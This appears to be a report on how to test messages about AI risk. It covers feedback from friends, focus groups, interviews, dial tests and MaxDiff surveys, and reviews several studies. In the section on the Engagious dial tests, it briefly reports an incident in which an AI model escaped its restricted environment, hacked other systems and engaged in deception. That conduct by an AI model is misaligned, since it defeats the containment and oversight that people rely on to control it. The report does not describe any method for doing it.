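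Speakers expected their spouses to understand them better than strangers would, but the two groups did about equally well. Listeners were also more confident when the speaker was their spouse (6.17 out of 10) than when it was a stranger (5.18). Neither the speakers' confidence nor the listeners' correlated with accuracy. The usual explanation, which *Familiarity breeds overconfidence* (2021) repeats, is that people start from their own point of view and adjust it too little. The game used spoken phrases without context, so it can't show how often spouses misread a leaflet, but it gives an author good reason to doubt a partner who says a draft is clear.

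The author's presence makes a friend's feedback even less reliable. When a friend looks puzzled, the author explains, the friend nods, and both come away thinking that the draft works. Even just reading the draft aloud can make it clearer, because the friend hears stress and pauses that the public won't. *Egocentrism over e-mail* found that people overestimate how well their e-mails convey what they mean. Writers "hear" a sentence as sarcastic or funny and forget that the recipient can't.

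### The case for five readers

Testing on a handful of friends has a respected precedent in software design. Nielsen and Landauer analysed 11 studies in which either ordinary users or specialists looked for problems in an interface. On average, one person found 31% of the problems. Their model assumes that each additional person finds the same share of those that remain, so five people find about 84%. This is the source of the popular rule that five users are enough. For a medium-sized project, the ratio of benefits to costs was highest at about four testers or evaluators, though adding more was still worth the money up to 16.

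The share of problems that one person found varied around the average, from 12% to 58% depending on the study. At those rates, five people would find between 47% and 99% of the problems. In a test of an office software package, 15 users found 145 problems, but only one user found each of 76 of them, so more users would probably have found more problems.

Critics have also criticized the popular reading of the rule. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that five users find 85% only of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, and mostly miss rarer ones. Averages can also mislead. Suppose half of a draft's faults affect 60% of readers and the other half affect 2%. The average is 31%, but five readers would find only 54% of the faults, because they would keep finding the same obvious ones.

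Small tests are still useful, because five readers can reveal a fault that affects 60% of a draft's audience. But the research supports testing with five people who resemble the audience. Nielsen and Landauer noted that the number of problems a test finds depends partly on whether the test users represent the real ones. Nielsen (2000) recommended testing three or four people from each group when a product has two distinct groups of users. An organisation that writes for both churchgoers and trade unionists would therefore need readers from both groups, and five of the author's former classmates might not include any from either.

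### Why unrepresentative samples sometimes work

Research on survey experiments may also support testing messages on friends. Researchers often use convenience samples, made up of people who are easy to recruit, because samples that represent a whole country are expensive. In 2015 Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues compared the two kinds of sample in 20 experiments and found a correlation of 0.75 between the estimated effects. When 12 experiments were later replicated on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the correlation with the original results was 0.85 across 40 pairs of estimates.

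If online workers can stand in for the nation, it seems fair to ask why friends can't. Part of the answer is that these experiments measured how much messages changed people's responses. Online workers leaned further left than the public, but most of the messages seem to have had similar effects on different kinds of people, so the lean largely cancelled out of the average treatment effects.

When an author asks five friends whether a draft makes sense, there is no control group to cancel out the ways the friends differ from the audience. They differ in what they already know, and comprehension depends heavily on that. Even in experiments, results from different samples match less closely when a message affects some groups more than others. One comparison of such cases found a correlation of only 0.41. The experiments also used hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom had never met the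 researcher.

### Cheap improvements

The most useful change is to recruit strangers, which costs little. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. At that rate, ten people would have cost under $16. A comprehension check takes longer than Wilson's three-minute survey, but even at several times the price, ten people would cost less than an hour of most employees' time. Participants may now paste the draft into a chatbot and submit its summary as their typed answer, so a short call is safer.

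It is also easier to find new readers for each revision among strangers. Usability researchers recommend testing with a few people, fixing the problems that come up, and testing again. Friends who have read one draft are no longer first-time readers, so three rounds of five readers would use up 15 friends. Many authors would run out of suitable friends before they finished the leaflet.

An author who has to use acquaintances should pick distant ones who have never heard the argument, and have them read the draft separately. Ideally, a colleague who can truthfully say "I didn't write this" hands it over. Anyone else in the room should keep quiet while the person reads. If the reader asks what a word means, the tester should record the question as a finding before answering it.

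Finally, the tester should ask for a retelling instead of an opinion. Friends may answer yes to "Is this clear?" out of politeness. Even an honest yes isn't much more informative, because in Savitsky and colleagues' research, people's confidence that they had understood did not predict whether they had. It is much harder to give a merely polite answer to "What is this asking for, and why?" The author should write down beforehand which points a correct answer must contain, because someone who knows what the text means can read the right answer into almost any vague reply.

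## Focus groups, interviews and dial tests

The focus group is the best-known way to hear, in people's own words, what they make of a message. Krueger (2015), in *Overview of Focus Groups*, traces it to the Second World War, when the sociologist Robert Merton studied morale in the American armed forces. Merton found that people revealed sensitive information when they felt safe and were among people like themselves. Most academics then ignored the method for decades, but market researchers took it up in the 1950s and built an industry around it.

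### Running a focus group

The organisers first decide whose reactions they need, in terms specific enough for a recruiter to use, such as "churchgoers over 50 who have never read a book about AI" rather than "reasonably well-educated adults". The recruiter then sends candidates a screening questionnaire to check that they fit the description and to exclude people who work in technology or marketing or who regularly attend focus groups for the money. A good questionnaire hides the topic among several others, because an invitation to discuss the dangers of AI would mostly attract people who already have strong feelings about it. Payment helps to attract people without such feelings. *The Flourishing Child*, the plan for a trial of an online tool for parents, offers each participant a $50 voucher.

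A typical focus group has five to eight members. Krueger warns that in groups of more than a dozen, people can't find a pause to speak in and start whispering to their neighbours. Members should have something relevant in common, because people disclose more to those who resemble them. For example, people with little schooling may hold back in a group with graduates, according to McGee's *Should you do individual interviews or focus groups?*, part of a US government guide to clear writing. An organisation with several audiences therefore holds separate groups for each.

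The moderator works from a discussion guide, a list of open questions that runs from the general to the specific. In a message test, the moderator should ask what comes to mind when participants hear about AI, and note the words they use, before showing them anything, because participants who have seen the message will borrow words from it.

Then the group sees the message as the public would, so a video should play once, without an introduction. Before anyone speaks, everyone writes down what they think the message says and underlines anything that seems odd. These notes record each person's first reading, which the discussion may change.

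Next the moderator probes with follow-up questions, because someone who says that a leaflet is "a bit much" might mean that it is too long, too frightening or too certain. Good probes are neutral, such as "What makes you say that?" or "What do you think 'alignment' means there?" If a participant asks what a word means, the moderator asks what they took it to mean. Krueger also advises moderators not to show approval, even through body language, or push the group towards agreement.

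Afterwards, researchers code the transcripts. They attach a short label to each relevant passage, such as "thinks AI means robots", gather the labels into themes, and compare the themes across groups. A point that comes up in every group deserves more weight than one that a single talkative person made ten times. Coding involves judgement, so ideally two people do it separately and check how often they agree. Some of that agreement will be luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

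kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues (2025), in *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding*, give an example of why correcting for chance agreement matters. Two coders marked people's definitions of climate terms as wrong, partly correct or correct. They agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. When they marked whether people had confused a term with something else, they agreed 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.66. Confusions were rare, so both coders usually answered "no" and would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance.

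Organisers stop when new groups add little, a point researchers call saturation. It tends to come early. *Experiences and lessons learned from community-engaged recruitment*, about a breast cancer study, cites an analysis of 40 focus groups in which two to six groups were enough to find 90% of the themes, and three to find the most common ones. *The Flourishing Child* describes a plan to hold two groups, revise the questions if necessary, and then hold two more.

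Those numbers apply to each type of audience, so an organisation with four audiences might need a dozen groups. Saturation is also a loose standard. *What about N?* (Carlsen and Glenton, 2011), a review of 220 focus group papers, points out that textbooks recommend it but give little practical advice on how to reach it. A researcher who uses broad labels, such as "worried about technology", will stop finding new themes sooner than one who uses narrow labels.

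### How a group changes what people say

People in a group want to look sensible. According to Krueger, shoppers in focus groups have said that they care most about the quality of their family's food, but when researchers looked in their kitchens, the food was sometimes quite different. Participants who don't know the answer to a question may be embarrassed to say so and invent something plausible. This is a particular problem for existential risk, because hardly anyone arrives with a settled opinion on engineered pandemics, but participants will probably give one if a moderator asks.

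Focus group participants also hear each other's answers. If the first speaker confidently explains that "alignment" means keeping AI obedient, the moderator can no longer find out how the other seven would have understood the word on their own. A skilled moderator can restrain a dominant speaker, but polite agreement is harder to notice. *Focus versus nominal group interviews* compared ordinary focus groups with "nominal" groups, whose members interact as little as possible, and found that the nominal groups suggested significantly more ways to improve a service.

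McGee advises holding more than one group per round, partly because the results depend heavily on the moderator's skill and on who happens to attend. An employee who wrote the leaflet is a poor choice of moderator, for the same reasons that authors shouldn't test drafts on their own friends.

Even a well-run focus group gives little information about how common a reaction is. If three out of eight people misread a phrase, the true share in the audience could be between about 9% and 76%, and that range assumes that the eight people are a random sample and didn't influence each other. There is also no control group. People who favour regulating AI at the end of the session may have favoured it when they arrived, or they may have been persuaded by an hour and a half of discussion, which people reading a leaflet won't have.

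Individual interviews avoid the influence of other participants, and they give each person far more time. In a typical group of seven or eight, McGee calculates, each person speaks for less than ten minutes. Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices*, compared groups, interviews and a written survey as ways to collect views on a new kind of brain surgery from patients, relatives, medical staff and policy experts:

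| Method | Participants | Themes found | Themes no other method found | Researchers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | 18 | 34 | 4 | 95 |
| Interviews | 17 | 58 | 19 | 315 |
| Written survey | 43 | 42 | 9 | 81 |

The interviews produced the most themes, but they also involved much more conversation. The five focus groups lasted 45 minutes each, less than four hours in all, while the researchers held 28 interviews, most about an hour long. Per hour of work, the focus groups produced about twice as many themes as the interviews. But focus group participants tended to stress agreement and support for each other, which is not much help to someone looking for faults.

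FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT* describes a larger comparison, in which Guest and colleagues randomly assigned 350 African American men in North Carolina to 40 focus groups or 40 individual interviews. The same woman led every session and asked the same questions. When she asked the men to name the most common health problems in their community, the interviews produced 31 different answers in total and the groups, with about eight men each, produced 32.

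Sensitive personal information seemed to come up more in the groups than in the interviews, which surprised FHI 360's reviewer, but the groups also included many more men. Mental illness, for example, came up 15 times among the 310 men in the groups, or about once for every 21 men, and six times in the interviews, or about once for every seven men. Groups may still be a good choice if the moderator's time is the main expense. The result may also depend on the moderator, a white woman. Some of the men might have found it easier to talk to her with others present.

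Neither experiment tested whether people understood a text. McGee recommends interviews for that, because the interviewer can watch one reader closely and no other participant can supply the answer. Focus groups are more useful earlier, when an organisation wants to hear its audience argue about a subject in its own words. For example, Stone's *UK AI Compass Report* quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us," where a campaigner might have written "concentration of power".

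### Thinking aloud and retelling

In a think-aloud interview, a person says what they are thinking as they read a draft. The interviewer says almost nothing except "keep talking" and notes where the reader hesitates, goes back, skips a paragraph or sounds annoyed. This catches problems that people forget by the end of the page. But people who have to comment on every line probably read more carefully than they would at home. The method can also miss misunderstandings, since someone who wrongly thinks they understand "alignment" has no reason to mention it.

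Retelling catches more of those. The interviewer takes the draft away and asks the reader to explain it as if to a friend who hasn't seen it, then asks about particular phrases. McGee also suggests giving people a task that requires them to use the text. For a campaign leaflet, the interviewer might describe a new law and ask whether the organisation behind the leaflet would support it. A reader who doesn't understand "binding safety standards" can still repeat the phrase from memory, but will find it harder to apply.

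There is some direct evidence that readers find problems professionals don't predict. In *Expert judgements versus reader feedback* (1996), 15 technical writers tried to predict the problems readers would have with a public information brochure, and 30 members of its target audience then gave their reactions, partly by thinking aloud. The writers predicted only a small proportion of the readers' problems. They also listed many that no reader mentioned, and agreed little with each other. Some of these may have been real problems, because readers can't report a misunderstanding they haven't noticed. Still, one colleague's list of faults is a poor substitute for asking readers.

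Interviews can show which terms an audience misunderstands. In a study led by Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California, an interviewer asked 20 Americans to explain eight terms from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to Reinsberg and colleagues, 35% of participants confused "mitigation" with something like mediation, and 40% took an "unprecedented transition" to be an unplanned or unpredictable one. One participant told the researchers, "It sounds like you're talking over people" (Ignon, *Climate change challenge*).

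Twenty people were enough to find most of the misunderstandings. The first ten interviews revealed 88% of them and the last three revealed none, according to USC. That fits the detection formula for test readers, which implies that ten people are very likely to catch a common misreading. But 20 people are too few to show how common each misunderstanding is, as Bruine de Bruin acknowledged in Anthropocene's *People don't know what climate experts are talking about* (2021). If 35% of a random sample of 20 make a mistake, the true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 59%. When Reinsberg and colleagues tested the same terms on 285 people, mostly students in Germany, only 3% confused mitigation with mediation or negotiation. The difference between the two studies is too large to be chance alone, and the students' better education is a likely reason.

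That later study tested Bruine de Bruin's suggested improvements in an experiment. Half of the participants read the original sentences and half read revised versions, then everyone defined each term in their own words. The revisions raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.66 out of 1, but the improvement was clear for only two of the eight terms, "tipping point" and "carbon dioxide removal". The revised sentence about "adaptation" made people feel they understood the term better, but it did not significantly improve their definitions. Part of the overall gain may not reflect better understanding, because the revised sentences contained short explanations that participants could repeat. The revisions did not make people significantly more willing to live sustainably.

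Fixing one problem in a text can create another, so each revision needs its own test. McGee suggests about 5 to 15 interviews per round, and would rather hold fewer interviews per round than fewer rounds. Someone who can afford 18 interviews would do better to hold three rounds of six than one round of 18.

### The mental models method

Asking readers to retell a draft may show that they misunderstood it without showing why. Researchers can look for the reason before anyone writes the draft by using the mental models approach, developed by M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman. They compare experts' map of a risk with what the audience believes. A mental model is the mixture of facts, assumptions and values that a person uses to explain how something works. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, a chapter from the online edition of their book, Morgan, Fischhoff and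 colleagues (2012) argue that a good communication concentrates on what people need to know but don't know yet.

In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff write that researchers ask members of the audience what decisions they face before mapping what experts know. The map is an influence diagram, in which arrows connect each factor to the things it affects. A diagram of AI risk might have an arrow from competition between companies to the time they spend on safety testing, and another from testing to the chance of releasing a dangerous system.

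An interview with a member of the audience might begin with "Tell me about AI" and follow whatever the person brings up, then turn to parts of the experts' diagram they haven't mentioned. These interviews almost always turn up something unexpected. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, people assumed that it contaminated a home for a very long time, like toxic waste, when it was actually easy to deal with. More statistics about the danger would not have corrected that belief, and might have made the problem seem even more hopeless. Sometimes the experts are missing something. In Kenya, food safety specialists wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant, and didn't know that shoppers avoided disinfected meat because they feared the chemicals. In such cases, the researchers add the missing factor to the diagram.

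The mental models approach has a good reputation but has been tested little. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in 2014, found over 100 papers that used it, but only 12 in which researchers had produced a communication and tested it. All 12 reported a benefit on at least one measure, most often knowledge, but only five reported assigning participants at random, and only four specifically tested the material on its target audience. Many of the researchers also wrote their own knowledge questions, which could favour their material over the brochure they compared it with.

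One of the better results came from a video for young women about contraception and sexually transmitted diseases. A test of knowledge alone would have missed its benefit, because women who saw it learned no more than women who got a book or brochure. But after six months, the women who got a book or brochure were twice as likely to have a diagnosed infection.

The review adds that a quicker method might work nearly as well, and that nobody had fairly compared it with the full process. The full process is probably too expensive for a small charity. But people's basic assumptions about AI don't depend on which charity is writing to them, so one good set of interviews could serve the whole field.

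### The Engagious dial tests

In a dial test, each member of a focus group turns a dial or moves a slider while a message plays, usually to show how convincing or appealing they find it at that moment. Software averages the readings for each type of participant and plots them as a line, so a researcher might see conservatives' ratings drop at the word "regulation". The moderator can then ask why. Participants give their readings before the discussion starts, so they are less likely to copy each other.

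The dial records how effective people think a message is, not whether they understand it, and someone who has stopped following may just leave the dial where it is. The lines also look more precise than they are. Suppose readings run from 0 to 100 and people's scores have a standard deviation of 25. The difference between the averages of two groups of eight then has a standard error of 25 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 12.5 points, so even a 20-point gap could be due to chance.

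Engagious tested messages on AI risk this way with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. The firm expected that a script should begin with problems people already worried about, such as jobs and harm to children, then introduce catastrophic risks, and end with a call for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues also favour starting with nearby harms such as job losses, based on research that included focus groups.

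The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, full details emerged of an incident in which an AI model had escaped from its restricted environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the incident and reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering, and many were horrified.

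These sessions can't establish that a real event persuades sceptics better than a warning from people they distrust, though that is plausible. Engagious published no scores or group sizes, so nobody else can judge how large the effect was or whether chance could explain it. The news also changed at the same time as the message. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident before their session, which makes it less likely that coverage of it had already changed their minds, but other AI news in those weeks could have made them more receptive. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, including an open acknowledgement that the subject sounded like science fiction. To isolate the effect of the incident, it would have had to show both versions to randomly chosen people in the same week.

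Participants' explanations are useful even without scores. The claim that AI is making people dumber did poorly in the first round because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. A rating alone would have shown that the claim was weak but not why. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States placed on itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals had different doubts, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

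In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That could matter a great deal to a campaign that mainly wants new laws. But people who support a policy in a friendly discussion may change their minds when organised opponents argue against it. Engagious did test an opposing script, which promised huge gains in health, food production and economic growth. Participants disbelieved many of its claims, though an industry campaign would presumably produce a more persuasive script.

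### Open questions for hundreds of people

Researchers can also collect people's own words by putting open questions in a survey. In August 2023, Rethink Priorities published its study of why some Americans rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. It recruited 1,101 people through Prolific, asked whether they agreed with the statement, and had them explain their answer. One researcher coded the comments of the 342 people who disagreed, and a second reviewed the coding and added his own. A comment could fall under several themes:

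| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The comments showed that the statement was ambiguous in calling for AI risk to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. As Rethink Priorities points out, a reader could take this to mean that AI is just as important as the other risks, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it should be somewhere on the list. Many of those who disagreed seem to have read it the first way. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Some of these people might still support action on AI.

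Other comments show beliefs that a writer would have to address. Several people thought that AI could do only what humans had programmed it to do, and one didn't see why anybody couldn't just switch off the computer. Many saw no need to worry because AI was not yet dangerous, but they didn't say why there would be time to act later. People who work on AI safety might not think to answer that argument, because it seems obviously incomplete to them.

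The 342 comments give far more precise percentages than a few focus groups could. If the commenters were a random sample of those who disagreed, the margin of error on the 36% would be about 5 points. But they were paid volunteers, and Rethink Priorities did not weight the results to match the population. The answers also date from 2023, and "not yet" may be a less common objection now that AI systems are much more capable.

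With the larger sample, nobody can ask a follow-up question. Someone who wrote "I think there are much more pressing issues than AI" might have meant that AI was harmless or that it was the world's second-biggest problem. Rethink Priorities recommended interviews or focus groups to find out. Longer answers may help a little. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 American adults answered open questions aloud into a microphone, and the firm transcribed and categorised their answers. In *FOCUS POLL*, Slingshot Strategies argues that this preserves contradictions and mixed feelings that multiple-choice questions would lose. But the method still depends on people explaining themselves without a moderator to prompt them.

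Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions. They may react to the statement first and think of a justification only when asked for one. They may also have several reasons, so that answering the one they gave would leave them just as opposed. Dropping the comparison with nuclear war would remove a complaint that many people made, but it might not persuade any of them. Rethink Priorities suggests testing this with an experiment.

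## Surveys that ask people to rate or rank messages

An organisation with several drafts to choose from can ask a large number of people which ones they find most convincing. This costs less than an experiment because each person can judge many messages in one sitting, and it produces a ranking that is easy to read. But these surveys measure perceived effectiveness, and health researchers have argued for years about whether it ranks messages in the same order as their actual effects. The conclusions of a prominent test of messages on AI risk depend on whether it does.

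### Rating scales

In a rating survey, people read a message and score it on a fixed scale. In a typical set of questions, from the University of North Carolina, smokers rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). According to *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages*, the first is "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke", and the other two are about concern for one's health and whether smoking seems unpleasant. Researchers add up the answers and compare the totals.

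Some surveys have people rate their own reaction to a message, while others have them rate the message itself, for example on whether it is powerful, convincing or worth remembering. Questions about people's own reactions seem more promising, because someone can admire a well-made film about nuclear war without being moved by it.

Average ratings tend to be close together. *Developing health and environmental warning messages about red meat* reports a survey in which 1,199 Americans rated warnings on a five-point scale. The eight health warnings averaged between 2.46 and 2.75, and the ten environmental ones between 2.20 and 2.32. The diabetes warning did clearly worse than the other seven health warnings, but only two of the 21 possible pairs among those seven showed a statistically significant difference. The ratings helped identify a weak message (diabetes) and a weak subject (the environment),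 but they were almost no help in choosing between "colon cancer" and "heart damage".

The averages also depend on who answers and whom the question is about, so an average of 3.8 out of 5 has no fixed meaning. In *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness*, 195 people judged messages encouraging bowel cancer screening. People under 50, who were not the target audience, gave ratings that were too low. Ratings also rose when the question was about people in a more abstract sense, so the same leaflet can score higher on "Would this persuade people?" than on "Would this persuade you?"

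### Maximum difference scaling

Some people give nearly everything a 4, while others never go above 2. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, gets round this by making people choose. Respondents see a small set of messages and pick the best and the worst. Then they see another set, and another, so that messages appear several times beside different rivals. The simplest score counts the picks:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

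Suppose a message appears 3,500 times across the survey, and people choose it as best 1,050 times and as worst 700 times. Its score is (1,050 − 700) ÷ 3,500 = 0.10. Scores range from −1, for a message chosen as worst every time, to 1, for a message chosen as best every time. If people picked at random from sets of four, they would choose the message as best and as worst about 875 times each, for a score close to 0.

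The margin of error on that 0.10 would be about 0.02 if every showing were independent. But each person sees the same message several times and will probably react similarly each time, so the real margin could be nearly twice as large.

A single score can also hide disagreement. *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people* uses a simpler version, in which 147 people each picked the most and least effective message from a list. A warning about several types of cancer scored highest, at 0.285, with 29.9% choosing it as most effective and 1.4% as least effective. An appeal for a smoke-free campus and a warning about addiction had similar scores, 0.068 and 0.061, but people disagreed more about the campus appeal, which 14.3% chose as most effective and 7.5% as least effective. The figures for the addiction warning were 7.5% and 1.4%. A campaign that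 needs to avoid annoying people might prefer the addiction warning.

Analysts often replace the simple count with a statistical model. It gives each message an appeal, u, and treats the chance that someone picks message i as the best in a set as

exp(u_i) ÷ sum of exp(u_j) over every message j in the set

Adding the same amount to every message's appeal leaves these chances unchanged, so no amount of this data can show whether all the messages are strong or all are weak. The simple count has the same limit because each question produces one "best" and one "worst". If all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero.

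### The October 2025 test of AI messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations ran a MaxDiff survey of 1,063 Americans. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. Respondents saw each message about 3.3 times on average, for a total of about 3,500 showings per message.

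Trippenbach and colleagues took several sensible precautions. They recruited respondents through five survey panels with demographic quotas, then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They also kept the messages as similar in length as they could, so that a theme wouldn't win just because its messages were shorter.

Trippenbach and colleagues chose MaxDiff because people asked to rate messages often give high marks to most of them. Picking a best and a worst forces people to choose between messages, and it is easier than putting 18 of them in order. It also removes differences in how generously people rate. The researchers add that MaxDiff resembles real decisions, in which people have to set priorities. This reason is less convincing, because a member of the public usually sees one message and decides whether to ignore it, rather than choosing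 between four as a campaign manager does.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children were also near the top. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last overall. For jobs and children, messages that stressed a risk did better than those that told a story or appealed to what other people think.

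According to the paper's abstract, existential risk ranked last "across all demographics", but the detailed results are more mixed. Most groups ranked it last or next to last, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it above two other themes. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. The theme of weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A group that campaigns among students would want to see students' results before dropping a theme.

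Messages about jobs did best in the survey, but focus group participants rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action. Although they cared a great deal about work, they tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The survey was meant to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but according to its method section, respondents chose the most and least "compelling" message. Someone may find a warning about layoffs compelling and respond by retraining instead of contacting a representative. Social Change Lab's British trial is consistent with this, since job loss scored far below environmental harms on willingness to act.

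Children may be a safer theme for a campaign. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, and the theme also appealed to people without children. In the focus groups, participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides had been in the news because of their involvement with chatbots.

### What last place can and can't mean

In the survey, Americans found these three messages about existential risk less compelling than most of the other 15. That finding is narrower than Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

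The survey had no control group, so its results can't show whether a message works well, barely works or puts people off. For example, a message about jobs might lead an extra 12 people in every 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction an extra 8. If people's choices matched these effects, jobs would come first and extinction last, although both messages worked very well. The order would be the same if the true figures were 1.2 and 0.8, or if the extinction message put people off.

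Low-ranked themes can still influence people. *Predictive Validity of an Empirical Approach for Selecting Promising Message Topics* (2016) describes a randomised experiment comparing messages on themes that a selection method had marked as promising with messages on less promising ones. The researchers expected the promising themes to do better, but all the messages raised people's intentions. The less promising messages seem to have worked partly by changing beliefs they did not directly address. Extinction messages might do something similar, for example by making parents worry about their children's future. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* adds that a small difference between two kinds of message doesn't mean that either is ineffective.

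The evidence on the other side is limited and weak. Wilson reports that after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These are readers' own accounts of how they changed, so, like the MaxDiff scores, they can't show whether the subject works.

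Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. The low average for mental health came largely from one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average was zero. If different wordings on the same theme typically vary by 0.10 in score, the average of three has a standard error of 0.10 ÷ √3, or about 0.06, even with a million respondents. Only testing more messages would reduce that error. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a small number of messages, but still conclude that the theme matters more than how a message presents it.

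Finally, the people who ran the test had a strategy in mind. The paper argues that campaigns should start with harms close to people's own lives and use the resulting pressure to win laws, such as compulsory safety testing, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. The result may still be right, but a good message about extinction is difficult to write, and a team that expects the theme to fail may not try as hard. A fairer test would invite supporters of each theme to write their own messages.

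### The psychological argument

Besides the survey, the case against leading with extinction rests on psychological arguments. Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to explain why people are reluctant to think about death. The theory holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and existing view of the world, which can lead them to play down or reject the message. The tendency to misjudge exponential growth affects even well-educated people who know about it, and it makes scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. People also remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is easier with a lost job than with an AI takeover.

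*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample that Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite as a success in mobilising the public. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of other cities. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI catastrophe.

This reply is reasonable, but both it and the test results support the point about personal experience much more than the point about death. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they came ahead of inequality and mental health. The stories about children that most upset the focus groups were about suicides. If people simply avoided messages about death, both subjects should have done badly. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are extending these theories to AI messages by inference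 and have not tested them there directly.

They also point to the lack of a mass movement after three years of public warnings, and to the very low number of internet searches for "AI extinction". Polling supports their case less clearly. The paper describes concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60%. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which builds on the paper's argument, says the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The two figures may come from different questions, but a campaigner would need to know which is right before blaming extinction messages for a decline. Message ratings can't settle whether campaigns should talk about extinction at all, because that depends partly on honesty and on what the campaign is trying to achieve.

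### Why a strong correlation can still pick the wrong message

Even if the MaxDiff scores are precise and the messages were all well written, an organisation still needs to know whether the messages people prefer are the ones that change what they think or do. The same question applies to the dial readings in Engagious' sessions.

The main evidence that people's ratings are useful is a 2007 review by Dillard, Weber and Vail, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. It combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after adjusting for unreliable measurement. The reviewers concluded that such judgements were valuable for choosing messages, but also asked whether the judgements were biased and whether they caused the attitudes or the reverse. *Does perceived message effectiveness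 cause persuasion or vice versa?* argues that finding a message effective leads to persuasion, based on analyses that began with two studies of frightening messages.

Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, objects that these correlations compare people, while a campaign has to compare messages. A small invented example shows why this matters. Three people read message A and three others read message B. They rate the message out of 10, then say how strongly they support regulating AI:

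| Reader | Rating of A | Support after A | Rating of B | Support after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Undecided | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Sceptical | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and support is 0.92, meaning people who like the message they read also tend to support regulation. But message A has the higher average rating, while message B produces more support, so anyone who chose by ratings would choose the less effective message.

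The high correlation arises because worried readers like nearly any message about AI risk and already want regulation, while sceptics do neither. It would appear even if neither message had any effect. Similarly, in health research, smokers who already plan to quit rate anti-smoking adverts higher than committed smokers do, and they are also more likely to quit later, whether or not the adverts influenced them.

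MaxDiff removes part of this problem because each person compares several messages, so enthusiasm for the subject can't raise all the scores at once. But it still measures only which messages people prefer.

O'Keefe's 2018 review collected 151 comparisons between pairs of messages for which studies had measured both perceived and actual effectiveness. The message that people judged more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58% of the comparisons, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the perceived and actual rankings was about zero (−0.05).

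Ratings could still be useful despite the 58% figure. If the 151 comparisons were independent, the true figure could be between about 50% and 66%, and accuracy near the top of that range would help someone who had to choose quickly. Experimental results are also noisy, so the ratings were probably right in some of the comparisons counted as wrong. Still, 58% is too low to justify treating a ranking based on ratings as a measure of persuasion.

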